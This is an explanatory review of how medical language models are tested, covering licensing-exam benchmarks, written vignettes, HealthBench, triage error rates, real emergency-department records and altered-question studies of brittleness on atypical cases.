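# Medical language models on textbook cases, atypical cases and real patients

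## What is being compared, and the terms used

A language model is an AI system that reads and writes text, and a chatbot is a consumer product built on one, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Language models get close to the maximum score on medical examinations and do very well on written cases. They often do worse when a disease appears with signs other than the main ones in textbooks (an atypical presentation), when the model has to ask for the facts, or when the user has no medical training. Researchers have measured all three declines, but their tests differ in how much of a doctor's work has been done before the model sees the case.

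### One patient in four tests

An invented patient, a student of twenty, gets a severe headache while working in a library. The pain peaks in about a minute, she feels sick and her neck is stiff. The danger is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed over the surface of the brain, often from a burst aneurysm (a weak, swollen stretch of artery). NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, treats a sudden severe headache that peaks within one to five minutes as a red flag for such a bleed. Most people with a headache like hers do not have one. Clinicians who suspect one outside hospital should still send the patient to an emergency department immediately, because a burst aneurysm can bleed again, and the risk is highest in the first 24 hours.

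In a medical examination, the student reads a paragraph describing a patient and chooses from five possible diagnoses. The examiner has already picked out the facts that matter and put them into medical language, such as "thunderclap headache" and "photophobia". The examiner has also left out details like a missed lunch or a looming deadline, and made sure that one of the five answers is right.

A vignette is a short written case in which someone has already selected and ordered the relevant facts, such as how long the student's headache took to peak. It may look just like the examination paragraph without the five options, so the model has to produce the diagnosis itself. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, point out that clinicians mostly write vignettes in hindsight, when they know the diagnosis, the laboratory results and the clinical examination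 findings, none of which a patient at home has. The cases tend to be clear-cut, and the mix of emergencies and trivial complaints seldom matches the mix among real users.

In a conversation the student might open with "awful headache, can't work, what can I take?" The model then has to ask how quickly the pain came on, which NICE tells clinicians to establish. If it doesn't ask, it may never learn the one fact that distinguishes her case from an ordinary headache. Researchers call obtaining facts through questions and tests "elicitation". In many experiments the model questions a simulated patient, meaning an actor or a second language model that answers from a script, so there is a complete and truthful account for it to draw out. Some studies run the same cases in both a static setting, where the model gets the full case at the start, and a conversational setting, where it has to uncover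 the facts through questions. The difference in accuracy is the gathering loss. A model that is right on 80 cases in 100 when it reads them and on 60 when it has to ask has a gathering loss of 20 percentage points.

At a clinic visit, nobody has prepared the case in advance. The student may blame a hangover, or be too drowsy to describe the pain, in which case NICE advises asking anyone who saw it begin. Some patients with a bleed have only vague symptoms, and doctors are more likely to miss those. Confirming the diagnosis also takes time. A CT scan is most accurate within six hours of the first pain, and if a later scan shows nothing, a lumbar puncture (a sample of the fluid around the spinal cord) has to wait until at least twelve hours after the onset. A model in this setting usually serves as decision support, which is software that advises the clinician making the decision.

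### From symptom to outcome

Whether a model does the student any good depends on a chain of six links, and most studies test only a few of them.

| Link | In the student's case | Studies that test it |
|---|---|---|
| The patient notices something | She registers that the pain was sudden | Studies of people with their own symptoms |
| The facts reach the model | She mentions the onset, or the model asks | Conversations with simulated patients, lay users or real patients |
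| The model infers | It considers a bleed | All kinds, including examinations and vignettes |
| The model recommends | Emergency department, now | Any study that scores the advice given |
| A person acts | She goes | Experiments with lay users, and studies in clinics |
| An outcome follows | Doctors find the bleed and treat it before it recurs | Trials and other studies that follow patients through care |

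A lay user is someone without medical training who consults a chatbot. Experiments often assign lay users an invented illness, so at the fifth link these studies test what people say they would do.

Failures compound along the chain. If each of the first five links held in nine cases out of ten, and failures were independent, about 59 patients in 100 would get through all five (0.9⁵). Real links are not independent, because a good question can repair a vague first message and a doctor can catch a bad suggestion. The calculation only illustrates why a score from one link should not be read as a forecast for the whole chain.

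Two studies from 2026 test different parts of the chain. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave a consumer health product 60 vignettes written by clinicians and scored its advice, which tests only inference and recommendation. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, had 13,917 Fitbit app users describe their own symptoms, in their own words, to an experimental chatbot from Google. That covers the links from noticing to inference but not care, since the chatbot's suggestions had no part in anyone's treatment. The early links are worth testing separately because, in an Oxford experiment cited by Breda and colleagues, accuracy fell steeply once laypeople had to convey the facts.

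Kopka and Feufel recommend testing systems in three stages. Vignettes come first because they are cheap and screen out weak systems. They measure only what Kopka and Feufel call "technical accuracy", so the second stage is a study of whether people make better decisions with the system. The third is a clinical trial with real patients.

### Scoring a diagnosis

A differential diagnosis is a ranked list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k on that list. Suppose a model's list for the student is migraine, tension headache, subarachnoid haemorrhage, meningitis and sinusitis, in that order. If she has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, the list counts as incorrect for top-1 accuracy but correct for top-3 and top-5.

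Top-k accuracy stays level or rises as k grows, so comparing one study's top-5 figure with another's top-1 figure is not very informative. *Performance of Large Language Models Across Diagnostic Tasks*, a review of oral and facial pathology, describes a test in which ChatGPT-4, now an old model, listed the correct diagnosis in 80.18% of outputs and ranked it first in 61.80%. Specialists scored 86.64% and 82.28% on the same measures, so the model trailed them by about 6 points on the first and 20 on the second.

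"Correct" here means matching the reference answer, the diagnosis or course of action that the study's clinicians fixed in advance. Kopka and Feufel found studies that relied on a single physician, several physicians, or the researchers themselves to set the reference answer. They expect reliable reference answers to be especially hard to set for atypical cases.

### Scoring advice on urgency

The student needs to know what to do before she needs a diagnosis. A disposition is the recommended course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and triage is deciding how urgently a person needs care. Ramaswamy and colleagues use four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and go to the emergency department. Under-triage is advice less urgent than the reference answer, and over-triage is advice that is more urgent. Under-triage is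 the more dangerous error because it can delay life-saving treatment, while over-triage mainly fills waiting rooms. For the student, "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours" is only one level below the correct advice, but it could keep her at home on the day when a second bleed is most likely.

Ten invented cases show how the rates come about.

| Case | Reference answer | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
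| Headache, worst within a minute | Emergency | 24–48 hours | Under-triage |
| Drooping face, weak arm | Emergency | Emergency | Correct |
| Burning on passing urine | 24–48 hours | Emergency | Over-triage |
| Earache with fever for three days | 24–48 hours | 24–48 hours | Correct |
| Redness spreading from a cut | 24–48 hours | 24–48 hours | Correct |
| Sore knee for two months | Weeks | Weeks | Correct |
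| Heartburn most nights | Weeks | Weeks | Correct |
| Tiredness for three months | Weeks | 24–48 hours | Over-triage |
| Runny nose for two days | Home | Weeks | Over-triage |
| Mild sunburn | Home | Home | Correct |

Six of the ten answers are correct, an accuracy of 60%. Three are over-triage (30%) and one is under-triage. That one mistake can be accurately reported as an under-triage rate of 10% across all answers or 50% among emergencies, because there were only two emergencies and the model missed one.

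Over-triage has a similar problem, because research on injured patients uses two different formulas for it. Both start with the number of patients who received the urgent response without needing it. *Calculating trauma triage precision* divides that number by all the patients who received the urgent response. Here the model sent two people to the emergency department and one did not need it, so over-triage is 50%. *The advanced machine learner XGBoost did not reduce prehospital trauma mistriage* divides by all the patients who did not need the urgent response. There were eight of them here, so over-triage is 12.5%.

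Accuracy also depends on the number of urgency levels. Kopka and Feufel favour three (emergency, non-emergency, self-care) so that studies can be compared. On that scale, "weeks" and "24–48 hours" both become non-emergency, so the advice to the tired patient counts as correct and accuracy rises to 70%, although the model's answers are unchanged. Some researchers also report how often advice is safe, which *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation* defines as the right urgency or higher. By that definition, the model above gives safe advice in nine of the ten cases. A program that sent everybody to the emergency department would give safe advice in all ten cases, but its advice would be accurate in only two.

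These choices change published results a lot. In *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation*, a Swedish study of hospital trauma alarms, 50 severely injured patients arrived without a full trauma team under the old rules. They were 4.8% of the 1,037 patients for whom no full team turned out, but 53.8% of the 93 who were severely injured. The difference is smaller for a recent language model. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged the case in 4.7% of all its answers to questions about breathing problems and in 8.0% of those about high-risk cases. The rate among emergencies is the one that matters to a patient who has an emergency.

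### How many people ask

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (23 July 2026). OpenAI gave a figure of over 230 million in January, in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), and repeated it on 18 June, in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), so the rise probably took longer than the five weeks between the last two announcements.

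Most of these people are not in the student's position. OpenAI's count includes questions about laboratory results, insurance and healthy routines, and Breda and colleagues cite an estimate that close to 20% of health conversations with AI involve assessing symptoms or discussing a condition. The person typing is also not always the patient. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026) reports an OpenAI estimate that Americans send more than 40 million messages a week about someone else's healthcare. In these messages, someone other than the patient describes any symptoms to the model.

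Press accounts confuse health questions in general with use of ChatGPT Health, a separate product that let people connect their medical records. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release about the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, says that about 40 million people were using ChatGPT Health daily within weeks of its release. The same number appears in OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), where it counts everyone who asks any version of ChatGPT about healthcare on a given day. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) published the number on 5 January, two days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health with a waiting list and a small group of early users. Access stayed limited until the American release in July. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026) misreported 300 million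 people as 300 million questions, although OpenAI counts healthcare messages in the billions each week. An error rate measured on ChatGPT Health in February therefore cannot simply be multiplied by 40 million people a day.

### Brittleness

A system is brittle if it performs well in familiar conditions but its performance drops sharply, often without warning, outside them. Engineers worried about brittleness long before language models. David Woods, who studies how people and machines work together, discussed a train crash in Washington, D.C., with Communications of the ACM. Wet leaves on the track may have been the cause, and the automatic control had no provision for them. "The automation system functioned as it was designed," Woods said, but its engineers had not anticipated the situation. Testing only the cases that designers can think of will not find such a fault. According to a plenary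 lecture for the IEEE Control Systems Society, every system eventually meets other cases, because its resources are finite and the world keeps changing. People who have come to rely on the system may then have to take over at the worst moment.

General-purpose language models looked like a partial remedy for the limits of traditional symptom checkers, which accept only the answers their designers listed and cover only the diseases they entered. A language model accepts any wording and is trained on an enormous range of text, including reports of rare cases, so it should encounter far fewer patients who are unlike anything in its training text. But nobody can list what such a model has learned well, and its wrong answers can read as fluently as its correct ones.

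## Scores on medical examinations and written cases

### MedQA

Qiao Jin, a medical AI researcher, describes MedQA as perhaps the most common multiple-choice test of medical language models. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020) introduced the test, whose questions come from professional examinations in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. The English part has 12,723 questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors take before they can practise there. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) lists 11,450 of them for developing a system and 1,273 for testing it.

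*Emerging Challenges in Personalized Medicine* (2023) includes a question about an 18-year-old who arrives in an emergency room unconscious and smelling of alcohol. The question includes his blood results and the fact that breaking down the alcohol has raised the ratio of NADH to NAD+ (two forms of a molecule that carries electrons inside cells) in his liver. The candidate has to choose which of four reactions this favours. The answer is the conversion of oxaloacetate to malate, the only one of the four that uses up NADH, so someone who knows that biochemistry can answer without considering the patient.

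The score is the percentage of questions on which the model picks the right option, and random guessing would get about 25%. As Jin points out, a computer can mark the answers without clinical experts. However, this marking usually ignores the reasoning behind the choice.

In 2020 the best systems, which looked up textbook passages and then tried to extract the answer, did poorly. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (2022), Liévin, Hother and colleagues had an expert examine the reasoning that models wrote out, and found that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, could often read a question properly, recall the relevant knowledge and reason with it. According to Peter Attia's *Clinical performance of AI models*, top models now routinely exceed 90% on examinations where medical students average 59.3%. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, recalls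 that the company OpenEvidence announced a perfect score on the USMLE in the summer of 2025. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (June 2026) gives a figure of about 92 for the top models.

### Case conferences and other hard written cases

In a clinicopathological conference, a doctor works through the record of a real and usually puzzling case and commits to a diagnosis, with no list of options to choose from, before hearing what the pathologist found. The New England Journal of Medicine has published these conferences for over a century, and developers have tested diagnostic software on them since the 1950s.

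*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, Science, 2026) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024 that newer ones have since replaced, on 143 of these cases. Two physicians graded each differential diagnosis from 0 to 5, with 5 for a list that contained the exact diagnosis. The model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 52% of cases and included it in its list in 78.3%, or 97.9% if very close or only helpful suggestions also count. In 136 cases, the physicians also assessed the model's choice of next test and judged it correct in 87.5%.

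The same answers can be reported as a score of 52% or 98%. The preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient infected with *Erysipelothrix*, a bacterium that people usually catch from animals. The model ranked anthrax of the skin first and the correct infection third, and its answer still received the full 5 points. That list would be useful to a doctor who intends to check every diagnosis on it, but it would mislead a patient who acts on the first one.

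In a comparison on 101 of the conference cases, the model did better than a physician baseline from earlier research, both on its first diagnosis and on its first ten. The researchers then used two smaller sets of vignettes, one on diagnosis and one on management (what to do next for the patient). The table gives median scores out of 100.

| Vignettes | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Physicians with GPT-4 | Physicians with ordinary resources |
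|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management, 5 cases | 89 | 42 | 41 | 34 |
| Diagnosis, 6 cases | 97 | 92 | 76 | 74 |

The lead in management is too large to be due to chance. For diagnosis, Brodeur and colleagues estimated an advantage of 20.2 points over physicians with ordinary resources, but with only six cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 40.9.

In another experiment, on 20 teaching cases, two physicians marked how well each respondent had written up the clinical reasoning. The model got full marks on 78 of 80 write-ups and senior physicians on 28 of 80. The researchers also counted how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses each respondent listed, meaning the dangerous ones that a doctor should consider from the start. On this measure, the model had no significant advantage over senior physicians, trainees or GPT-4.

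In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a commentator writing as allenlimd objects that five of the study's six experiments used physician scores from earlier publications instead of testing doctors alongside the model. The commentator also argues that the marking schemes reward long lists, which a language model produces easily. Both points are fair, and the anthrax case illustrates the second.

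Results across the wider literature are also less favourable to AI. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that pooled 83 studies and found no detectable difference between generative AI and physicians overall, although expert physicians did better than the AI. The reviewers judged 76% of the studies to be at high risk of bias.

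### HealthBench

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health want a helpful reply rather than a ranked list of diseases, and OpenAI built HealthBench to grade such replies. According to TechRound, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped to produce it. It has 5,000 realistic conversations, each ending with a user's message that the model must answer. Physicians wrote a checklist for each conversation of what a good or bad answer would contain. The checklists have 48,562 criteria in total, each worth up to 10 points or carrying a penalty, and a second language model decides which ones the reply meets. Because the earlier messages are fixed, the test does not measure what the model would have asked earlier in the conversation.

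Suppose the checklist for the student with the sudden headache had four criteria: sending her to an emergency department now (10 points), mentioning a possible bleed (5), asking how fast the pain peaked (5) and using plain language (3). A reply that met every criterion except the first, and told her to see a doctor tomorrow, would earn 13 of 23 points, or 57%. A real checklist might deduct points for the bad advice, but readers still couldn't tell from an average score whether the model had missed the most important criterion.

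HealthBench scores rose quickly at first, from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 41.8% for o1 and 59.8% for o3, which came out in 2025, according to an OpenAI chart. They have since levelled off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 56.9% for GPT-6 Astra before any adjustment. OpenAI thinks the benchmark is approaching a "noise ceiling", where differences between the best models no longer mean much. It recommends HealthBench Professional instead, a set of 525 conversations that physicians wrote about clinical work.

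Longer replies have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI now adjusts for length. On HealthBench Professional, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter replies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 also gives scores with and without a length adjustment. Both companies published these figures in September 2026.

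| Test | GPT-6 Astra, raw | GPT-6 Astra, adjusted | Claude Fable 5.1, raw | Claude Fable 5.1, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.9 | 58.3 | 66.7 | 60 |
| HealthBench Professional | 68.2 | 64.7 | 74.2 | 62.1 |

On HealthBench Professional, Claude leads by 6 points before the adjustment for length and trails by 2.6 after it. The adjustment deducted 12.1 points from Claude's score, which by OpenAI's formula implies that its replies averaged about 6,100 characters, nearly twice the length of Astra's. Each company ran its own tests, and Anthropic used one of its own models as the grader, so small gaps between the two companies' scores are not very informative. The scores also do not represent the share of correct answers. Astra scores 36.6 on a version of HealthBench made up of hard conversations and 95.5 on another that uses criteria validated by at least two physicians.

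In June 2026, OpenAI reported that a panel of physicians had rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above replies that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The panel reviewed 3,500 responses. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI acknowledged a weakness of such comparisons when it launched HealthBench, which is that doctors do not normally answer medical questions in the style of a chatbot.

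### Chosen facts, answer options and memorised cases

These results show that language models have very broad medical knowledge and draw good inferences when someone has already assembled the facts. Brodeur and colleagues warn that several of their tests use cases that clinicians carefully "clean up," so the results may overstate how well a model would do with the messier data of ordinary practice.

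One weakness of multiple-choice questions is that the options give hints. If an examination question describes the student's headache, "subarachnoid haemorrhage" will be among the options, which reminds a candidate who had not thought of a bleed. Blind guessing adds little to a high score. A model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 92% corresponds to knowing about 89%. But a model can also eliminate implausible options, or recognise an answer that it could not have produced unaided. Researchers have looked for such shortcuts by altering the questions. The case conferences offer no options, and o1-preview still ranked the right diagnosis first in about half of them, so hints cannot fully explain the models' performance.

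A model's training data may also include the test questions. MedQA has been public since 2020 and HealthBench since 2025, and the training data of Claude Fable 5.1 runs to June 2026. Brodeur and colleagues checked for memorisation by comparing conference cases from before and after October 2023, when o1-preview's main training data ends. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases (87 of 109) and 73.5% of the later ones (25 of 34), a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few later cases, however, the check could easily have missed a real drop of 15 or 20 percentage points.

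The six diagnostic vignettes are better evidence because their owners have never released them publicly, to prevent memorisation. The median score for o1-preview on them was 97%. Memorisation may well inflate scores on published cases, but it can't explain this result.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who studies how people evaluate AI systems, argued in NEJM AI with Roxana Daneshjou and a colleague against relying on medical examinations as benchmarks. Raji told Science News (*Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*) that people decide to deploy a system on the basis of tests that do not resemble the situation in which they will use it, which leads to "a lot of hubris". Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), including Raji, argue in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that a medical benchmark must capture the real task before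 anyone can treat a higher score as progress. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Raji suggests asking clinicians how they work in practice and collecting the questions that people ask a system during a pilot.

A result from the hospital group Mass General Brigham supports this objection. Its researchers built a benchmark called BRIDGE from health records, case reports and consultations between patients and physicians. Medical Economics reports that the best model scored 44.8% on it, while top models score about 92% on examinations. However, BRIDGE's tasks also differ from those in examinations, so the 47-point gap does not measure the effect of messy text alone.

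In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski asks whether people would have dismissed the licensing examination as unrealistic if OpenEvidence's system had done badly on it, or treated the result as a weakness that needed fixing. Kucharski was not responding to Raji, but the question amounts to the best reply. Most people would surely have worried, and rightly, because a model that does not know what a thunderclap headache can mean will not help the student in any setting. This supports using the examination as a minimum requirement, much as Kopka and Feufel use vignettes to screen out weak systems. But MedQA scores have proved a poor guide to how well lay users do with a model, and now that all the leading models pass, the examination does little to help anyone choose between them.

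### Real emergency-department records

In their sixth experiment, Brodeur and colleagues used unedited patient records. They randomly selected patients from those who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston during a two-week period and were then admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. The published analysis covers 76 of these patients. OpenAI's o1, the full version of o1-preview, and two internal medicine physicians received the text of each record as it stood at three points, starting with the nurse's triage notes. The model and each physician listed up to five diagnoses.

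Two other physicians set the reference answers by reading each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits. They then graded the lists without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written each one. Software had put all the lists into the same format, and the graders could rarely identify the source. One answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time and the other 94.4%. The table gives the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

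| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the model was right about 51 patients and the two physicians about 42 and 38. By admission, its lead over the better physician had shrunk to two patients. "It works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department," Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, said in an interview quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World ER Patients in a New Study*. That is fair for written records, which contain abbreviations, gaps and irrelevant findings, and journal editors had not selected these patients as diagnostic puzzles. Strong performance therefore extends beyond textbook cases, and the model that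 achieved it is now about two years old.

The comparison is narrower than some headlines suggested. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to a press release that said the model was better than doctors at "emergency room decisions". The task was to write a second opinion that did not affect anyone's treatment. Brodeur and colleagues note that deciding how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately makes up most of an emergency doctor's job, and matters more at that point than the exact diagnosis. Because the hospital had admitted every patient in the sample, the experiment could not show whether the model recognises people who can safely go home.

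The triage data also included a presumptive diagnosis, and by admission the notes included the treating doctors' assessment and plan, so part of the model's 81.6% may come from conclusions those doctors had already reached. Even the sparse first note depended on a nurse asking the patient what was wrong, measuring the vital signs and writing down what seemed important.

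## Atypical presentations and altered questions

A model can get a familiar case right by weighing the facts or by recognising the type of case and giving the usual answer. Both methods lead to the same diagnosis for a typical patient, so an ordinary examination score does not show which one the model used. They lead to different answers when a patient looks like a case of one disease but has another. Researchers therefore change a question so that the familiar answer becomes wrong, and count how often a model still gives it.

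People have this habit too. In 1942 Abraham Luchins described how people who had solved several puzzles with one formula kept using it when a simpler method would work. Suppose three jars hold 23, 49 and 3 units of water and the task is to measure out 20. Someone who has just solved several similar puzzles will often fill the largest jar, pour off 23 units and then pour off 3 units twice, although it is quicker to fill the 23-unit jar and pour off 3. Psychologists call this fixation on a practised method the Einstellung effect, and several medical tests for language models are now designed to trigger it.

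### One case with one fact changed

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The cases come from DDXPlus, a large collection of simulated patients. The second case in each pair copies the first except for the evidence that decides the diagnosis. One pair describes a 22-year-old man who smokes.

| | Original case | Altered case |
|---|---|---|
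| Symptoms | Sudden stabbing chest pain, breathlessness, fast pulse, low oxygen | The same |
| Family history | Collapsed lung | The same |
| His own history | Collapsed lung | Blood clot in a deep vein |
| Reference answer | Collapsed lung | Pulmonary embolism |

A pulmonary embolism is a clot lodged in the arteries of the lung. The clot usually starts in a deep vein, so the new fact makes an embolism more likely. Everything else still fits a collapsed lung, so that wrong answer is tempting. The model that Chen and colleagues used as an example diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

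For every 100 pairs of original and altered cases, GPT-5 diagnosed about 54 of the originals correctly. On the altered versions of those 54, it repeated the old diagnosis in 28 (about half), gave the correct new one in 16 and named a third disease in 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the old diagnosis in 61% of the altered cases whose originals it had solved, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 43%. GPT-5 left the decisive fact out of its written reasoning in more than a third of its errors.

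Chen and colleagues reduced these failures by having a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, list the patient's findings separately from its first guesses, look up evidence that would distinguish the candidate diagnoses, and check for findings that each disease should have caused but the patient did not have. The share of pairs in which it got both cases right rose from 11.9% to 19.9%, and to 24.2% when the system could also draw on several hundred training cases from the same source. Part of the further gain may come from familiarity with the way the pairs were written.

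The example also shows why these figures are hard to interpret. A previous clot does not rule out a collapsed lung in a young smoker whose relative had one, and a doctor would order a scan to find out. Chen and colleagues chose cases in which the true diagnosis and its closest rival were almost equally likely, which helps explain why GPT-5 got only about half of the unaltered ones right. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and judged 96.1% valid, but no physicians took the test. The 28 repeated diagnoses therefore include some that a careful doctor might also have given.

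### Taking away the correct option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", without changing the descriptions of the patients. In one question, the correct option had been "Reassurance". A model that had worked out that the patient needed no treatment should reject the remaining options and choose the new one.

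A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of the 100 questions, and the researchers used only those. The other 32 may have failed the check because examination questions often ask for the best of several reasonable steps, so deleting the best one can make the second-best correct.

All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57 and o3-mini from 65 to 54. Both are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps at length before they answer. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each answered 18 to 25 fewer questions correctly.

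Bedi and colleagues conclude that these systems are more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest. That seems right, but a model that could only recognise familiar options would have had to guess, and would have got about 17 of the 68 questions right. Even Llama did clearly better than that. The altered questions are also harder for a reason that has little to do with medicine. A candidate has to be confident that every other option is wrong to choose "None of the other answers", but only has to spot the right option in the original version. Licensing examinations seldom offer such an option, and no doctors sat the altered version, so nobody knows how many more questions they would have got wrong.

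The two reasoning models' smaller losses suggest that the weakness was already shrinking in early 2025. Later evidence is mixed. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical tests, including gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models with an adjustable amount of reasoning. More reasoning improved the pair's results on almost every test, but not on a set of questions in which none of the options is correct.

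### Questions written to trigger a habit

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents the Medical Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (mARC-QA), a set of 100 new questions that need no specialist knowledge. At least two of three physicians had to agree that each question was reasonable for a new medical graduate.

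Some questions pair a familiar cue with a fact that makes it irrelevant. In one, a lethargic patient takes a blood thinner, which normally raises concern about a brain bleed, but the patient has no brain. GPT-4o still considered a bleed possible because the patient's brainwave recording was abnormal. Other questions give a laboratory value just past the usual treatment threshold, along with the reason that threshold does not apply to the patient. About half of all the questions (53) include the option of seeking more information, so the candidate must recognize when it is too early to act.

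The wrong answers can be strange. In a question about a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 proposed measuring the pressure on the forehead with a special cuff, which does not exist. The model applied the sensible habit of rechecking a doubtful reading in a way that made no sense.

Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. With so few physicians, the human average is uncertain by several points. The physicians also had a two-hour limit, or 72 seconds per question, and more time would probably have increased their lead.

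On 20 of the 100 questions, at least three of the five physicians chose the wrong answer. Over 15 attempts at each of those 20, DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on nine and reliably wrong on eight. Kim and colleagues argue that if the questions were flawed, the model would have wavered between answers. This is not fully convincing, because a good model would also look reliably wrong on a question with the wrong answer marked as correct. However, this doubt applies to only eight questions, and correcting them all would add at most eight points to the model's score. It would also raise the physicians' average, so faulty questions are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

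The models in that comparison date from 2024 and the first weeks of 2025. In newer tests by Warner and colleagues, the average score on mARC-QA was 36.8%, but only five of the 61 models were leading commercial ones and many of the others were small, so the average is a poor guide to how the best models now perform. Shuffling the answer options, which has no medical meaning, gave a more useful result. Grok 4's score on mARC-QA varied by 11 points when the order changed, compared with 2 points when the same order was repeated. The variation was 5 points against 3 for GPT-5.1, and 5 against 2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a test of 100 questions, differences of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance, but Grok 4's answers clearly depended on the order of the options.

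### How far a new fact should move a judgement

Doctors usually form a suspicion early and revise it as they learn more. Script concordance tests, which come from medical education, assess this kind of revision. The candidate reads a short case with a suspected diagnosis or a planned test or treatment, then learns one new fact. The candidate rates the effect of that fact from −2 (the diagnosis is now much less likely, or the plan much less appropriate) to +2 (much more likely or appropriate).

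Experienced clinicians answer the same questions, and their answers determine how many points each rating earns. The most common rating earns a full point, and the others earn less, in proportion to how many clinicians chose them. Suppose the student whose sudden headache suggested a bleed now says the pain built up over two hours. In a hypothetical panel of ten, six clinicians choose −1, three choose −2 and one chooses 0.

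| Candidate's rating | Clinicians who chose it | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| −1 | 6 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| +1 or +2 | 0 | 0 |

A model that sticks to the hypothesis of a bleed and treats the new fact as irrelevant scores 0.17. A model that almost entirely rejects the hypothesis scores 0.5, because three clinicians did the same.

McCoy and colleagues applied this method to language models in a 2025 NEJM AI paper. According to Warner and colleagues, the paper's public collection has 750 questions from ten international sets, in fields from emergency medicine to psychiatry, and human scores exist for several of the sets. The method's advantage over the other altered questions is that it builds disagreement among doctors into the marking. Its weakness is that it measures agreement with a panel, so a candidate who judges a new fact correctly loses marks if most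 of the panel overreact to it.

### Missing and swapped images

Many diagnoses depend on an image, such as a scan or a photograph of a rash. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on image questions from two medical journals, then altered the questions. Most of the tests used 175 questions that clinicians agreed required the image. Each question has five options, so guessing would get 20%. The table gives GPT-5's accuracy.

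| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Image removed | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options reordered, no image | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Options reordered, with image | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| All wrong options replaced by irrelevant ones, no image | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| All wrong options replaced by irrelevant ones, with image | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| Image swapped for one that fits a wrong option (40 questions) | 83.3% | 51.7% |

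Without the image, GPT-5 should have done no better than guessing, but it scored nearly twice as high as guessing would. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the wrong options, so the model must have been using the options themselves. Five diagnoses can hint at what the examiner had in mind only if they are related. GPT-5 may also have memorized some questions, since many of them are online. GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4% without the images because it usually declined to answer, which would be the better response in a clinic.

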